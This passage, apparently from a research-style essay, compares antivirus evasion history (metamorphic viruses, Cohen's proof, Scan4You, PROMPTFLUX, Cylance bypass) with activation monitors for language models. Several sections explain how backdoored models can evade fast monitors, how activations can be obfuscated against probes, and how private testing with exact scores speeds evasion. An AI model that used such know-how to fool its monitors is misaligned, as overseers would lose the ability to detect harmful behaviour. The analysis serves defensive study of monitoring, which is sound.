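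Other scanners looked for constants in what the code did instead of in the code itself. ACG, an older metamorphic virus, changed its instructions, but in one class of its copies, two registers held the same values each time the virus made a particular request to the operating system. A scanner could recognise these copies by running the program in an emulator and checking the registers at each such request. Most antivirus products still occasionally missed ACG in tests. Zmist took a program apart and inserted its own code between the program's instructions. One clue to its presence was a section of the file that took up much more space in memory than on disk, but compressed programs also have such sections, so the clue produced false alarms.

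According to Ször and Ferrie, adding detection for a single virus that existed only in researchers' collections could slow scanning by 5 to 15%. They expected metamorphic viruses to be one of the great challenges of the decade. But in 2007, Beaucamps reported that few viruses used the advanced techniques, and that those that did were often buggy and easy to stop.

Metamorphic viruses were probably rare partly because they were hard to write. Zmist needed 32 megabytes of working memory, a lot at the time, and it hid its code so well inside the host program that the code sometimes never ran. Virus writers may also have had little need for such elaborate disguise. Beaucamps notes that a well-made virus could spread very widely if defenders took a few hours or a day to respond. Neither reason is evidence that scanners would have coped if competent metamorphic viruses had become common.

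### Cohen's contradiction

Analysts found something constant in each of these viruses, but they had to look for it virus by virus. Cohen had already proved in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984) that no single method could work for all of them. He defined a virus as a program that infects other programs with a possibly altered copy of itself.

Suppose that someone has written a perfect detector, D. It reads the code of any program and always returns the correct answer, "virus" or "not a virus". Cohen's argument then describes a program, CV, that contains D and works as follows:

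1. CV runs D on CV's own code.
2. If D returns "virus", CV leaves other programs alone.
3. If D returns "not a virus", CV infects another program.

If D returns "virus", CV infects nothing, so it is not a virus and D is wrong. If D returns "not a virus", CV infects a program, so it is a virus and D is wrong. D could avoid both mistakes only by running forever, but a perfect detector has to answer. So no perfect detector exists, and the problem is called undecidable. 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024), a post on Juan Tapiador's blog, notes that the argument is practically the same as Turing's proof that no program can always determine whether another program will finish.

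D reads the program without running it, but Cohen argues that a detector that watches what a program does faces the same problem. His example is a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself is a virus by Cohen's definition, but only when its input is its own source code. To know when the compiler will act as a virus, a detector has to recognise such inputs by reading them, which is the original problem.

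Cohen used the same trick to show that no method can always determine whether two programs are versions of the same virus. Two programs can each run the method on the pair, then behave differently if it finds them equivalent and identically if it doesn't.

The proof assumes a detector that classifies every program and never makes a mistake. Real scanners leave some programs unclassified and make some mistakes. If false alarms are allowed, a scanner can flag CV, which then does no harm, and there is no contradiction. CV also has to contain D, and the proof gives no reason to think that ordinary viruses resemble CV.

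Cohen concluded that defenders can build a scheme to detect any particular virus, but attackers can write a virus that gets around any particular scheme. In one example, a virus marks infected programs with the number 1234567, and a modified run command refuses to start any program with that mark. The attacker then changes the mark to 123456. Cohen expected viruses and defences to keep adapting to each other, and suggested that defenders accept some false alarms and some missed viruses to catch many viruses. Evans (2017) similarly writes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that the impossibility of perfect detection does not make the task hopeless.

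### Known viruses can be hard too

Cohen's proof uses a different virus against each detector, so it doesn't rule out a perfect detector for any one virus. David Chess and Steve White showed in 2000 that for some viruses, an analyst can't write a perfect detector even after capturing a copy.

3OHA explains their argument. Every copy of their virus contains a subroutine that returns true or false. The program exits if the result is true and spreads if it is false. When it spreads, it can give its offspring a new subroutine chosen at random. For any detector C, one possible program of this form has a subroutine that runs C on the program itself. If C flags the program, the program exits, so it isn't a virus. If C passes the program, the program spreads, so it is a virus. C is therefore wrong about at least one program, however well C's author understands the virus.

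Again, the proof rules out only a detector that makes no errors. A scanner could flag every program with this structure, whatever its subroutine does. It would catch every working copy of the virus, and its false alarms would be programs that look just like the virus but exit without spreading, which few users would want anyway.

Both proofs allow programs of any size, but real viruses are short and scanners look for known ones. Spinellis (2003), in *Reliable Identification of Bounded-Length Viruses is NP-Complete*, found that the problem becomes solvable under these limits, but a reliable method may take too long to be practical.

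The proof uses a virus that carries a logical formula, such as "(A or B) and not A". Each generation tries one combination of true and false for the letters. If the formula is true for that combination, the virus sets a flag, and all later generations keep it set. The table shows the virus at each of the four combinations.

| Generation | A | B | Formula | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | false | false | not set |
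| 2 | true | false | false | not set |
| 3 | false | true | true | set |
| 4 | true | true | false | set |

Suppose a detector is given a program that looks like the last generation with its flag set. The program is a real descendant of the virus only if some combination makes the formula true. This is easy to check with two letters, but with 50 there are about a million billion combinations. Deciding whether a formula has a solution is an NP-complete problem, which means that a fast method for it would also give a fast method for thousands of other hard problems, and nobody has found one. A detector that was always fast and always right about this virus would be such a method.

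Spinellis also describes how a scanner can avoid this problem by ignoring the flag and reporting every program with the virus's general form. This takes time proportional to the program's length, and the only false alarms are programs that look like descendants of the virus but could never have descended from it. Spinellis thought users would probably accept those. The worry was that viruses might eventually vary so much that any pattern loose enough to catch them would also match many legitimate files.

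*Detecting Traditional Packers, Decisively*, by Bueno, Compton and colleagues, also shows that an impossible detection problem becomes merely hard under realistic limits. The problem is to detect whether a program unpacks hidden code and runs it. This is undecidable for an idealised computer with unlimited memory, but a real computer has limited memory and so a limited number of possible states. A detector can run the program and count its steps. If the count exceeds the number of possible states, the program must have repeated one and will loop forever. This method always gives an answer, but on a real computer it would take far longer than the age of the universe. If the question is only whether the program can unpack within a set number of steps, the problem is NP-complete.

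An NP-complete problem can still have many easy cases. Bueno and colleagues give the example of checking computer chips for design errors, which is also NP-complete in general. In the early 1980s, the software for this could handle designs with about 16 one-bit memory elements. Three decades later it could handle about 5,000, because researchers had found better ways to search. The theory sets a limit on the worst case, and we can infer little from it about the cases that chip designers or virus authors actually produce.

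### Reading a program and running it

In *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection*, Moser, Kruegel and Kirda used this kind of hardness to disguise programs from static analysis, which examines a program without running it. They replaced constants that a program needs, such as the address of its next instruction, with calculations that always produce the right values. In the strongest version, the calculation involves a formula that has no solution. The program gets its constant without solving the formula, but an analyser can be certain of the value in advance only by establishing that no solution exists.

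Researchers disguised three email worms and tested four commercial scanners, all of which had detected the originals. Kaspersky and Ikarus missed all three disguised worms, and McAfee and AntiVir missed one each. McAfee's scanner still caught two because its signatures came from the worms' data, which the disguise did not change. When the researchers overwrote that data, the scanner missed even the undisguised versions.

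A research detector that looked for a pattern of behaviour in the code did worse. It searched for instructions that would find the program's own file and copy it elsewhere, ignoring details such as which registers they used. It caught all three original worms but none of the disguised ones. Detectors that analysed the code more thoroughly depended more on values that the disguise concealed.

With a simpler version of the disguise, programs grew by 237% on average, and demanding ones ran about 50% slower. That would matter to most software companies, but it matters less to malware authors because their code runs on other people's computers. A scanner that treated the disguise itself as suspicious would also flag legitimate software, because some companies disguise their code to protect it from competitors.

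The proof applies only to detectors that don't run the program. When the program runs, it has to compute the concealed values, and anyone watching can read them. Moser and colleagues therefore recommended that defenders focus on methods that run the code.

An activation monitor is in this position because it reads values the model has just computed. But while a processor's manual specifies what many of a program's values mean, a neural network learns its own formats, so a monitor can read all the activations and still misinterpret them.

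### Networks always finish

Cohen's proof depends on programs that might run forever. A language model produces each token in one pass through its layers, which takes a fixed number of steps for a text of a given length. Anyone can find out what the model computes for a particular text by running it, so undecidability does not apply to a single pass. It could apply to an AI agent that can run indefinitely and store unlimited notes, if a monitor had to predict everything the agent would ever do, but activation monitors classify the current computation.

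A weaker form of the contradiction survives. Suppose a linear probe reads layer 31 of an 80-layer model. The probe computes one weighted sum, which the 49 later layers can easily compute too. A network could therefore behave harmfully exactly when this probe finds nothing. As with Cohen's CV, this means that a detector can't be right about every possible network, though the network that defeats it may never arise in practice. A monitor that needs more computation than the remaining layers can perform is safe from this construction.

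Computational hardness is a more serious problem than undecidability, because it affects even computations that always finish. A developer could in principle find out whether any text makes a model misbehave by trying every text, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 texts of 100 tokens, which is far too many to try. A monitor's task is easier because it only has to judge the text the model is currently processing.

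Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this easier task mathematically. A backdoor is a change that makes a function behave differently on a secret trigger, as in the sleeper agents that Anthropic trained. The researchers, most of them at the Alignment Research Center, defined a game between an attacker and a defender for functions that answer yes or no:

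1. The attacker chooses a normal function f and the distribution from which inputs come.
2. Chance picks a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function, f*, that gives a different answer from f on the trigger but agrees with f on all but a tiny share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input, or f* with the trigger, and has to determine which.

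The defender gets a complete description of the function and can be right half the time by guessing. The attacker knows the defender's method but can't choose the trigger. If the attacker could choose it, the defender could do no better than guess, because the attacker could make the normal and altered functions look alike. For example, if f gave an odd answer on one input, the attacker could correct that answer and use the result as f*.

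### When the defender wins

With unlimited computing power, the defender can win by learning a replacement for the function. It collects the function's answers on a random sample of inputs, learns a new function from them, and checks whether the two agree on the suspicious input. If ε is one in a million, a sample of 200,000 inputs has at least an 80% chance of containing none that the attacker altered. The new function will then probably give the original answer, and its disagreement with the backdoored function exposes the backdoor. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. The method described earlier for catching sleeper agents, which trains a clean model to imitate a suspect one, uses a similar idea.

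How well this works depends on how flexible the functions are. Mathematicians measure this by the VC dimension, d, the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible pattern of answers. Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender's best chance of winning is

1 − Θ(d·ε)

but never below one half. The symbol Θ means "proportional to, up to constant factors". The defender is almost certain to win when ε is much smaller than 1/d. A very flexible class gives the attacker room to change one answer without disturbing the others, and then learning from the other answers doesn't help.

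A practical defender also has to be fast. A fast defence exists for any class of functions that a fast method can learn. But the researchers proved that, under two standard assumptions from cryptography, no fast defence exists for circuits in general, meaning any yes-or-no calculation of reasonable size. One assumption is that a program can obfuscate a circuit, rewriting it so that nobody with realistic computing power can tell which of two equivalent circuits it started from. The attacker takes a function whose answers look random to anyone without a secret key, flips the answer on the trigger, and obfuscates the result. A fast defender then does barely better than chance.

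This result matters for activation monitors because the defender in the game has the entire circuit and the input. It can compute every intermediate value, the circuit's counterpart of activations, and it still loses. A large enough neural network can imitate any such circuit, so if the proof's assumptions hold, some networks have backdoors that no fast activation monitor can detect. The proof doesn't show that training would produce such a network. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, but they find it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in a looser sense.

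For some functions, however, looking inside is a better defence than learning. A decision tree runs yes-or-no tests on the input, one after another, until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 leaves, inputs are random strings of bits, and the attacker may change at most one answer in a trillion. An ordinary input has at most a 0.1% chance of reaching a leaf 20 or more tests deep (1,000/2^20). But to change so few answers, the attacker nearly always has to put the trigger at a leaf at least that deep. The defender can therefore count the tests and raise an alarm at 20.

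This takes no longer than running the tree once and uses no examples of the tree's behaviour. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it examines how the function reached its answer. It is the closest thing in their theory to a successful activation monitor. It works because a rare exception in a small tree has to leave a visible mark, which harmful behaviour in a neural network may or may not do.

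### One behaviour, many internal forms

The mechanistic approach has trouble with logical formulas. In an example that Thomas Read found for the paper, a normal formula outputs 1 when the last two of its n inputs are both 1. The backdoored formula is identical in its outputs, except that it also outputs 1 when every input but the last is 1.

One way to write the backdoored formula includes a part that checks whether the first n − 1 inputs are all 1. With 21 inputs set at random, that part switches on about one time in a million, and a monitor could raise an alarm whenever it did. But the formula can also be written as a nested series of smaller steps that mix the trigger with the normal calculation and give exactly the same answers. On random inputs, every step then receives each possible combination of values at least one time in eight, so the trigger produces nothing unusual at any single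 step.

One behaviour can have different internal forms, and a monitor that works on one form can fail on another. Neural networks have a simpler version of this variation. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, leaves the network's outputs unchanged but reorders its activations. Ten neurons can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, the same number as Ghost's ten subroutines. A probe trained on one order would apply its weights to the wrong neurons in another. This variation is easy to handle because the developer can retrain the probe, and a model in use doesn't reorder its neurons between replies.

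For a monitor, it matters more whether the different forms of harmful behaviour in a real model have something in common. The probe results described earlier are mixed. Some probes kept working across languages, or while a model played characters with false beliefs, which suggests that a model can reuse one internal form across very different texts. But a probe that detected prompted lies did much worse on lies produced by training.

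None of these experiments pressured the model to change its activations, so they show which forms a model uses but not which others it could use. Researchers who did apply such pressure have produced obfuscated activations, so at least some harmful behaviour can continue in a form that a given monitor misses. How much harmful behaviour can evade monitors this way is still an open question. A model that writes working attack code must represent what the code does in some form, but the theory doesn't require that form to stay on the same side of a particular probe's threshold.

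Christiano and colleagues note that a developer, unlike the defender in their game, can inspect the whole training process, including the data, which may be enough to find a trigger even in an obfuscated model. In their own construction, a defender with the attacker's original key could find the trigger easily. A defender could also rewrite a network into a simpler form before looking for unusual patterns, much as Christiano and colleagues suggest rewriting Read's formula and as scanners did with Etap. No fast method of rewriting can expose every backdoor, because it would amount to the general defence that they proved impossible. A practical method would have to work on the networks that training produces, which may be much easier to read than the ones in the proof. However, their game also makes the defender's task easier because the trigger is chosen at random. In a model that learned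 to deceive, the training data and the model's design would determine when it misbehaves, so a defence that relies on a random trigger might fail.

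## Services that let malware authors test against antivirus products

In the game that Christiano and colleagues analysed, the attacker knows exactly how the defender will decide. Malware authors rarely know this about a commercial scanner, so they find out by trial and error. An author can buy a scanner and test against it, but victims may use any of dozens of products. All of these need regular updates, and some may send suspicious files back to their makers. By 2009, criminals could pay someone else to run the tests.

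### Scan4You

Scan4You checked a customer's file against 30 antivirus products and reported the results. The customer could then change the code and check it again until few or no products detected it, according to The Daily Beast's *Russian Pleads Guilty to Aiding Massive Hacks in U.S*. Trend Micro's *The Rise and Fall of Scan4You* gives the price as 15 cents for a single check, or $30 a month for up to 100,000 checks. Trend Micro, an antivirus company that had followed the service since 2012, estimated that it earned at most $15,000 a month in 2013. That amount would buy 100,000 single checks, or 500 monthly subscriptions allowing up to 50 million checks in total.

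Legitimate scanning sites also run a file through many products, but they share it with the antivirus companies. One such site, VirusTotal, stores every uploaded file, according to heise's *Operation Endgame*. A malware author who tests five versions of a program there gives defenders five samples. Scan4You promised its customers never to share their files. In *United States v. Ruslans Bondars*, appeals judge Diaz (2020) considered this anonymity the key feature of the service.

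Two customers used the service for malware that caused large losses. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison* describes how the developer of Citadel, a malware toolkit, built Scan4You's checks into it so that its users could test without visiting the website. Criminals used Citadel to infect more than 11 million computers and caused over $500 million in fraud losses. Another customer tested a program that stole about 40 million card numbers from shops across the United States and cost one retailer about $292 million. The Daily Beast found that the details match the 2013 attack on Target. The thieves submitted four versions over two weeks, which would have cost 60 cents at the price of a single check, and then released the program on the Black Friday weekend.

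Scan4You went offline in May 2017, after the arrest of its operators, Ruslans Bondars and Jurijs Martisevs. At its height, it had at least thousands of users. The two had advertised it on hacking forums and used it to develop malware of their own. Martisevs pleaded guilty, and a US jury convicted Bondars in May 2018. Bondars argued that the service had legitimate uses, and a company might indeed want to check a confidential file without giving copies to strangers, but the appeals court upheld his conviction. The sentencing court gave him 14 years in prison and put the losses at $20.5 billion, more than 100,000 times what Trend Micro thought the service could have earned in a year.

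### AVCheck

AVCheck did the same job until 27 May 2025, when US, Dutch and Finnish authorities took it offline. The Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline* calls it one of the largest such services in the world but doesn't say how many users it had. The authorities seized three other sites at the same time, which The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware* lists as Crypt.guru, Cryptor.live and Cryptor.biz.

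The names refer to crypting, the use of software to disguise malware from antivirus programs. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* explains that criminals used crypting and testing together. Crypting supplied a new disguise, as Dark Avenger's engine had, and AVCheck reported whether the disguise worked, which the engine had not done.

Investigators made undercover purchases from the sites and connected email addresses in the data to ransomware groups, which lock victims' files and demand payment. SecurityWeek reported that investigators also seized AVCheck's database. The Dutch police put up a fake login page to warn users that the police knew about them. A service like this hides its customers from antivirus companies only until someone obtains its records.

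After Scan4You closed, Trend Micro saw no considerable growth at VirusCheckMate, Scan4You's largest remaining rival, and concluded that most of Scan4You's customers had stopped using such services altogether. This makes it less certain that a good testing service is essential for malware attacks, as the Dutch police say. The customers may have managed without testing, or they may have tested where Trend Micro couldn't see it. Trend Micro's figures covered checks of web addresses and not of files, and a criminal group can run its own collection of scanners, which is how Trend Micro thinks some of the commercial services began.

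### What private testing does to heuristic detection

Private testing weakens heuristic detection the most, because it lets malware authors check before release whether the rules for catching unseen malware will flag a new program.

In the invented points system described earlier, a program that copied itself into other programs and sent email scored 70 against a threshold of 60. If its author releases it untested, the scanner catches it on every computer. Testing lets the author find this out beforehand and revise the program until it passes. Suppose the rules flag 90% of new malware and each revision has an independent 10% chance of passing. The author needs ten attempts on average, and the scanner then flags none of the released copies, even though it flags 90% of the versions the author tests. The same can happen to a detector that learns its rules from examples.

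A report that gives each product's result is much more useful to a malware author than a single pass or fail. Suppose that 30 products each miss half of all versions, independently of one another. A random version gets past all 30 about once in a billion attempts (0.5^30). If the author can see which products raised an alarm, and can deal with them one at a time without undoing earlier progress, each product takes two attempts on average. That makes 60 in total, which would cost $9 at Scan4You's price for single checks. The difference between the two numbers comes entirely from the detail in the report. Neither number is realistic, because a change that gets past one product may alert another, and products share many of their blind spots.

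Heuristic rules are still useful because they catch malware from authors who don't test, and a rule may match something the malware needs in order to do harm. A passing result may also not last, because the antivirus company can change its rules the next day, and the author then has to test again. This may be one reason Scan4You sold checks by the hundred thousand.

Private testing also makes published detection rates harder to interpret. Suppose 1,000 new malicious programs appear in a week. Malware writers tested 300 of them against a certain scanner and released only versions it misses. The scanner flags 95% of the other 700, so on the first day it catches 665 of the 1,000, or 66.5%. A month later, once its maker has collected samples and written signatures, it might catch 990. A test on month-old samples mainly measures how quickly the company processes new malware, while a test on first-day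 samples comes closer to what the first victims experience. Neither test includes programs written for a single target that never reach a collection.

### Variants in bulk

Passing a test protects only the version that passed. Once an antivirus company has a sample, it can write a signature, and the author needs a new version. Crypting software produces new versions automatically by wrapping the same program differently for each customer or victim. An author can also keep the software that generates the variants on a server and send victims only the results. Analysts then can't take that software apart, as they could with the Dark Avenger engine, which travelled inside every virus that used it.

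The number of distinct malicious files grew accordingly. Griffin and colleagues reported that Symantec saw more than a million in 2008. Scan4You received millions while it operated. These totals mostly reflect the automated generation of variants. A program that makes one new variant per second produces 86,400 a day, all of which do the same thing. A company that relies on hashes needs a separate signature for each variant, while a detector that looks at what the program does may need only one rule for all of them.

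### Verdicts from the company's servers

Antivirus companies responded by moving part of the decision off the customer's computer. Trend Micro's manual for its OfficeScan product describes how the scanner looks files up on the company's servers, where most new signatures are stored. Trend Micro presents this as a way to respond faster and to save memory and network traffic, but it also means that a malware author who buys the product no longer has a complete copy of the detector.

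The author can still test a file by letting the scanner contact the server, but then the antivirus company learns about the file. Blocking the connection keeps the test private but leaves out part of the product. Scan4You had this problem with a feature that let customers check whether antivirus products considered a web address malicious. Some of these checks went to Trend Micro's servers, so Trend Micro could follow them despite Scan4You's promise of secrecy. At the trial, an FBI agent conceded that the investigation may have relied on information from Trend Micro.

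Antivirus products also began to monitor what programs do while they run. A malware author can't learn from a scan of a stored file whether the product would stop the program once it started encrypting the user's documents. To find out, the author has to install the product and run the malware, which takes longer than uploading a file. Disguising the code helps less against this monitoring, because a disguised program still has to encrypt the documents. But backup software also reads and writes large numbers of files, so behaviour alone doesn't prove malice.

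### When a new disguise is itself suspicious

When a malware author mass-produces variants of a file, a reputation system can treat the rarity of each variant as a warning sign. Antivirus products report which files they find on their users' computers, and the antivirus company counts how many computers have each file. Most people run the same popular programs, so a file that exists on only one computer is unusual.

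Suppose, with invented numbers, that a malware author wants to infect 10,000 computers and an antivirus product warns the user about any file it has found on fewer than 100 computers. The author has to decide how many versions to make. The antivirus company needs a signature for each version, but the first 99 victims of each version see a warning.

| Versions | Computers per version | Signatures needed | Victims who see a warning |
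|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 | 99 |
| 50 | 200 | 50 | 4,950 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

A malware author who sends every victim the same version avoids nearly all the warnings about uncommon files, but the antivirus company can then protect everyone else with one signature. Giving each victim a different version makes signatures useless, but every victim gets a warning. Private testing lets the author check whether a scanner recognises the code, but it can't prevent these warnings, because no change to the code can make a new file common.

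Rarity alone is weak evidence, because harmless files are also rare when they are new or when a company writes software for its own use. Suppose that 20,000 of a million downloads are of rare files, and that 1,000 of those are malicious, while 100 of the other 980,000 are malicious. Downloads of rare files are then malicious 5% of the time, almost 500 times the 0.01% rate for the others, but a product that blocked every rare file would still be wrong 19 times out of 20. The antivirus company has to combine rarity with other evidence, such as who published the file or what the program does.

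This method doesn't directly apply to language models, because nearly every conversation is unique, so being rare doesn't make one suspicious. The nearest equivalent is checking an account's history. Someone who triggers an alarm and then sends 40 slightly different versions of the same request stands out, even if the last version looks harmless on its own.

### Malware that asks a language model for new code

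Language models give malware authors another way to produce variants. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes PROMPTFLUX, a program that Google found in June 2025. It requests new code from Google's Gemini model for evading antivirus software. One variant was designed to have Gemini rewrite the entire program every hour. That would make PROMPTFLUX metamorphic, with a language model as its engine. Analysts can't work out what code this engine might write by taking it apart, as they did with Dark Avenger's.

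PROMPTFLUX was unfinished, however. Its author had switched off the function that would replace the old code with the new, and Google judged that the program couldn't yet compromise a victim's computer. Each rewritten version also had to carry instructions for the next rewrite and the same Gemini access key, which gave defenders something to look for. Because Google runs Gemini, the program depended on Google's service, and Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind the malware.

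More important for evasion, PROMPTFLUX got no feedback from scanners. Google describes it as rewriting itself on a timer, with no step that tests the result. An hourly rewrite produces only 24 versions a day, far fewer than an ordinary mutation engine can, and the malware's author can't tell which would evade detection.

Google's 2025 report lists five malware families with new AI features. Four query a language model or an AI tool, and the fifth contains text meant to get past security systems that use language models. Google had seen three of the five in real operations, but not PROMPTFLUX, the only one built to rewrite its own code. One of those three, PROMPTSTEAL, queries an open model for commands that collect documents and information about the computer. A Russian government-backed group used it against Ukraine.

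By May 2026, Google was also reporting a simpler use of language models (*GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, 2026). Attackers with suspected links to Russia had used two programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, that hide harmful code among harmless code written by a model. LONGSTREAM checks 32 times whether the computer is on daylight saving time. CANFAIL contains comments, apparently written by the model, that label certain blocks of code as unused. Such filler might make a file look more like an ordinary administrative script, but it also gives analysts something new to search for. Google called such AI-assisted disguise "often experimental".

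The security company Palo Alto Networks found little AI-enabled malware in use. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (McBroom, 2026) examined 405 samples that involved AI in some way, including some that only imitated AI brands. Only 12 had turned up on computers with the company's main protection product. About 97% existed only on VirusTotal and in sandboxes, the isolated systems where analysts run suspicious programs. McBroom reports that the company's products blocked every attempt to deliver a sample to a customer, using the same methods that stop conventional malware. In McBroom's view, AI changes how people write malware but not what the malware does on a computer.

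This is a vendor's assessment of its own products, and the collection probably under-represents careful malware authors, because those who test privately have no reason to upload samples to VirusTotal and malware that no one has noticed can't be in any collection. Still, the finding fits the earlier history. A language model can rewrite code in more ways than a mutation engine can, but the rewritten program still has to carry out the same task, such as stealing documents.

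Feedback may become easier to automate. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2026) reported that attackers were increasingly moving beyond basic prompting to systems of autonomous AI agents. An agent that could write a version of the malware, test it, read the result and try again would do the work that Scan4You's customers did themselves. It would still need a scanner that it could query without alerting the defender.

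### How much outsiders can learn about a monitor

The history of these services suggests that outsiders will learn to evade an activation monitor faster if they can test against it privately and get detailed results. How much of this they can do depends on where the model and the monitor run.

| What runs where | What an attempt reveals | Can the defender see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model and monitor on the attacker's computer | The exact score | No |
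| Model on the attacker's computer, monitor secret | The activations, without a score | No |
| Model and monitor on the developer's servers | Whether a reply arrives | Yes |

The first case can arise with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. If the developer publishes a probe along with the model, an attacker can compute the score for any prompt and see whether a change in wording lowers it from 0.95 to 0.94. Scan4You's reports listed detections and would not have shown such a small improvement. Somebody who only wants to misuse the model at home can run it without the probe. Evasion matters when another party, such as a company that offers the model as an online service, runs the probe and the attacker can test prompts on a private copy.

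Even if the company keeps its probe secret, an attacker can study the model's activations and guess what a probe might detect. Malware authors make a similar guess when they test against 30 products without knowing which one the victim has. The guess works better the more the secret probe resembles the probes an outsider would build, so a company that trains its probe on the same public examples as everyone else gains less from secrecy than one that collects its own.

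When a model runs on the developer's servers, a user sees neither the activations nor the monitor's score. The user also can't tell from a refusal whether the monitor raised an alarm or the model declined by itself, and so doesn't know what to change. The developer can also record every attempt. If it suspends an account after five alarms and every attempt raises one, the 60 attempts in the earlier example would use up 12 accounts. An attacker can open more accounts, but each one costs money and takes time.

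False alarms limit how strict the developer can be. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, a harmless user would trigger an average of one false alarm in 1,000 exchanges. If the alarms are independent, the chance of five or more is about 0.4%, so suspending users after five alarms would wrongly suspend nearly 4,000 of a million such users. But the alarms probably wouldn't be independent, because a biologist whose everyday questions resemble the probe's harmful examples would trigger it repeatedly.

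Secrecy also hurts defenders, because it keeps out researchers who would report the weaknesses they find. As a compromise, VirusTotal lets anybody test a file but gives defenders a copy. A developer could similarly let outsiders query a monitor on condition that the developer sees every query. Attackers could use this access too, but the developer would see their attempts.

The antivirus record suggests that hidden monitors will last longer, but it doesn't show by how much. Trend Micro's figures from after Scan4You closed cover a rival service's traffic, so they don't show whether the former customers' malware became easier to detect. Keeping a monitor secret from users also doesn't protect it from the developer's own training. If the monitor's score affects the reward, each training step is in effect a private test with an exact result, and the developer can run millions of them.

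## Machine-learning malware detectors

Many antivirus products combine hand-written detection rules with a classifier trained on examples of malicious and harmless programs. These classifiers are the closest technical precedent for probes, which learn from labelled activations in much the same way. People have deliberately evaded malware classifiers, but some of the classifiers' worst failures happened when no one was trying to evade them.

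### From a file to a score

A classifier works on numbers, so software first has to convert each file into a fixed list of them, called features. In Drebin, a research detector for Android apps, each feature is 1 if the app has a certain property and 0 if it doesn't (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021, *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection*). One feature records whether the app asks for permission to send text messages, another whether it asks to read the user's contacts, and others whether its code contains particular network addresses. Drebin multiplies each feature by a learned weight and adds up the results, as a linear probe does before applying the sigmoid.

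Other detectors use more varied features. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes a public collection of 3.2 million files, with 2,568 numbers for each Windows program. The numbers include how often each byte value occurs, the sizes of the file's sections, details of its digital signature, and the results of a search for 76 text patterns. The paper's classifier consists of 500 small decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features and adds or subtracts points depending on the results.

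Joyce and colleagues took their labels from other detectors. They counted a file as malicious if at least five unrelated antivirus products on VirusTotal flagged it, and as harmless if none did in a rescan at least 30 days after its first submission. They trained the classifier on 52 weeks of files and tested it on the next 12. Its recall was 94.5% at a false positive rate of 1%, though they note that many uses need a false positive rate below 0.1%.

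A probe takes its features from the language model, whereas engineers choose the features for a malware detector. They often choose properties that software can read without running the program. Many of these properties reflect how the author built the file more than what the program does, so an author can change them without breaking the malware.

### What Cylance's detector had learned to trust

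In July 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber announced a way to get malware past CylancePROTECT, a BlackBerry antivirus product that used a neural network to classify programs. According to the Tom's Hardware article *BlackBerry's Cylance AI Antivirus Defeated by Embarrassing Universal Bypass*, the network had a bias in favour of one video game. Some of the text in the game's files counted so strongly towards a harmless classification that malware containing it usually passed, even though the text had no effect on what the malware did.

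Skylight reported that a bypass of Cylance's antivirus worked for about 90% of 384 malicious programs. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) puts the success rate at about 85%, compared with 50% in Cylance's own tests, and describes the effort required as low in either case. BlackBerry (2019) denied that the bypass was universal, saying it affected only one of the product's anti-malware components, and only in certain circumstances.

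*When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti et al.) explains why a detector might have this kind of bias. Game companies disguise their code to prevent cheating and copying, and malware authors use similar techniques to hide from scanners. A detector that treats the disguise as suspicious will flag many games. If its developers correct this by making it trust games, malware authors can imitate a game.

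BlackBerry fixed the scoring on its own servers within three days of the announcement. Cylance said it had added checks for tampering to the software that extracts the features, changed the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center thought the remaining features would almost certainly leave enough room for tampering, and it advised developers to keep using signatures and hand-written rules alongside machine learning.

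Other learned detectors have the same weakness. Aghakhani and colleagues added content typical of harmless programs to 2,494 malicious programs that their classifier had detected, and the classifier then passed 2,483 of them. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) traces the problem to the way detectors add up evidence. Evidence of harmlessness has a negative weight in the sum, so enough of it can cancel any amount of evidence of malice. Spammers could exploit this more than twenty years ago by adding words common in legitimate email.

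### Attack and defence around PDFrate and Drebin

Li and colleagues describe how researchers repeatedly attacked and repaired two well-known detectors. One, PDFrate, detects malicious PDF documents. The first attackers built an imitation of PDFrate and altered malicious documents until the imitation passed them. The alterations also worked on PDFrate itself, lowering its scores from nearly 100% to a median of about 33%, according to Herzog and colleagues.

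Defenders then combined several different classifiers and treated a document as uncertain if the classifiers disagreed. Attackers evaded this defence by putting the malicious content inside a harmless document. The next defence analysed what a document's scripts would do, which resisted this attack but raised many false alarms.

Other researchers attacked PDFrate with an automated search that repeatedly altered a document and used the detector's score to choose the next change. Defenders limited what the detector revealed and how often anyone could query it, but a second search succeeded with less information. A more successful defence relied on features that the attackers' alterations did not change.

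The first attacks on Drebin changed a few features that had large weights. Defenders limited the size of the weights, so that an attacker would have to change many more features. Two later attacks defeated this defence, one by automated search and the other by transplanting pieces of harmless apps into malicious ones. Researchers developed defences against both, but Li and colleagues report that these defences still have a high false positive rate.

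Both sides in these contests were researchers, and Li and colleagues list the study of such attacks by real criminals as future work. The contests therefore show what a capable attacker could do, not how often anybody does it. Li and colleagues found no defence that works against every attack, and the effective defences often required the defender to know which changes the attacker could make, which nobody yet knows for activations.

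### Monotonic classifiers

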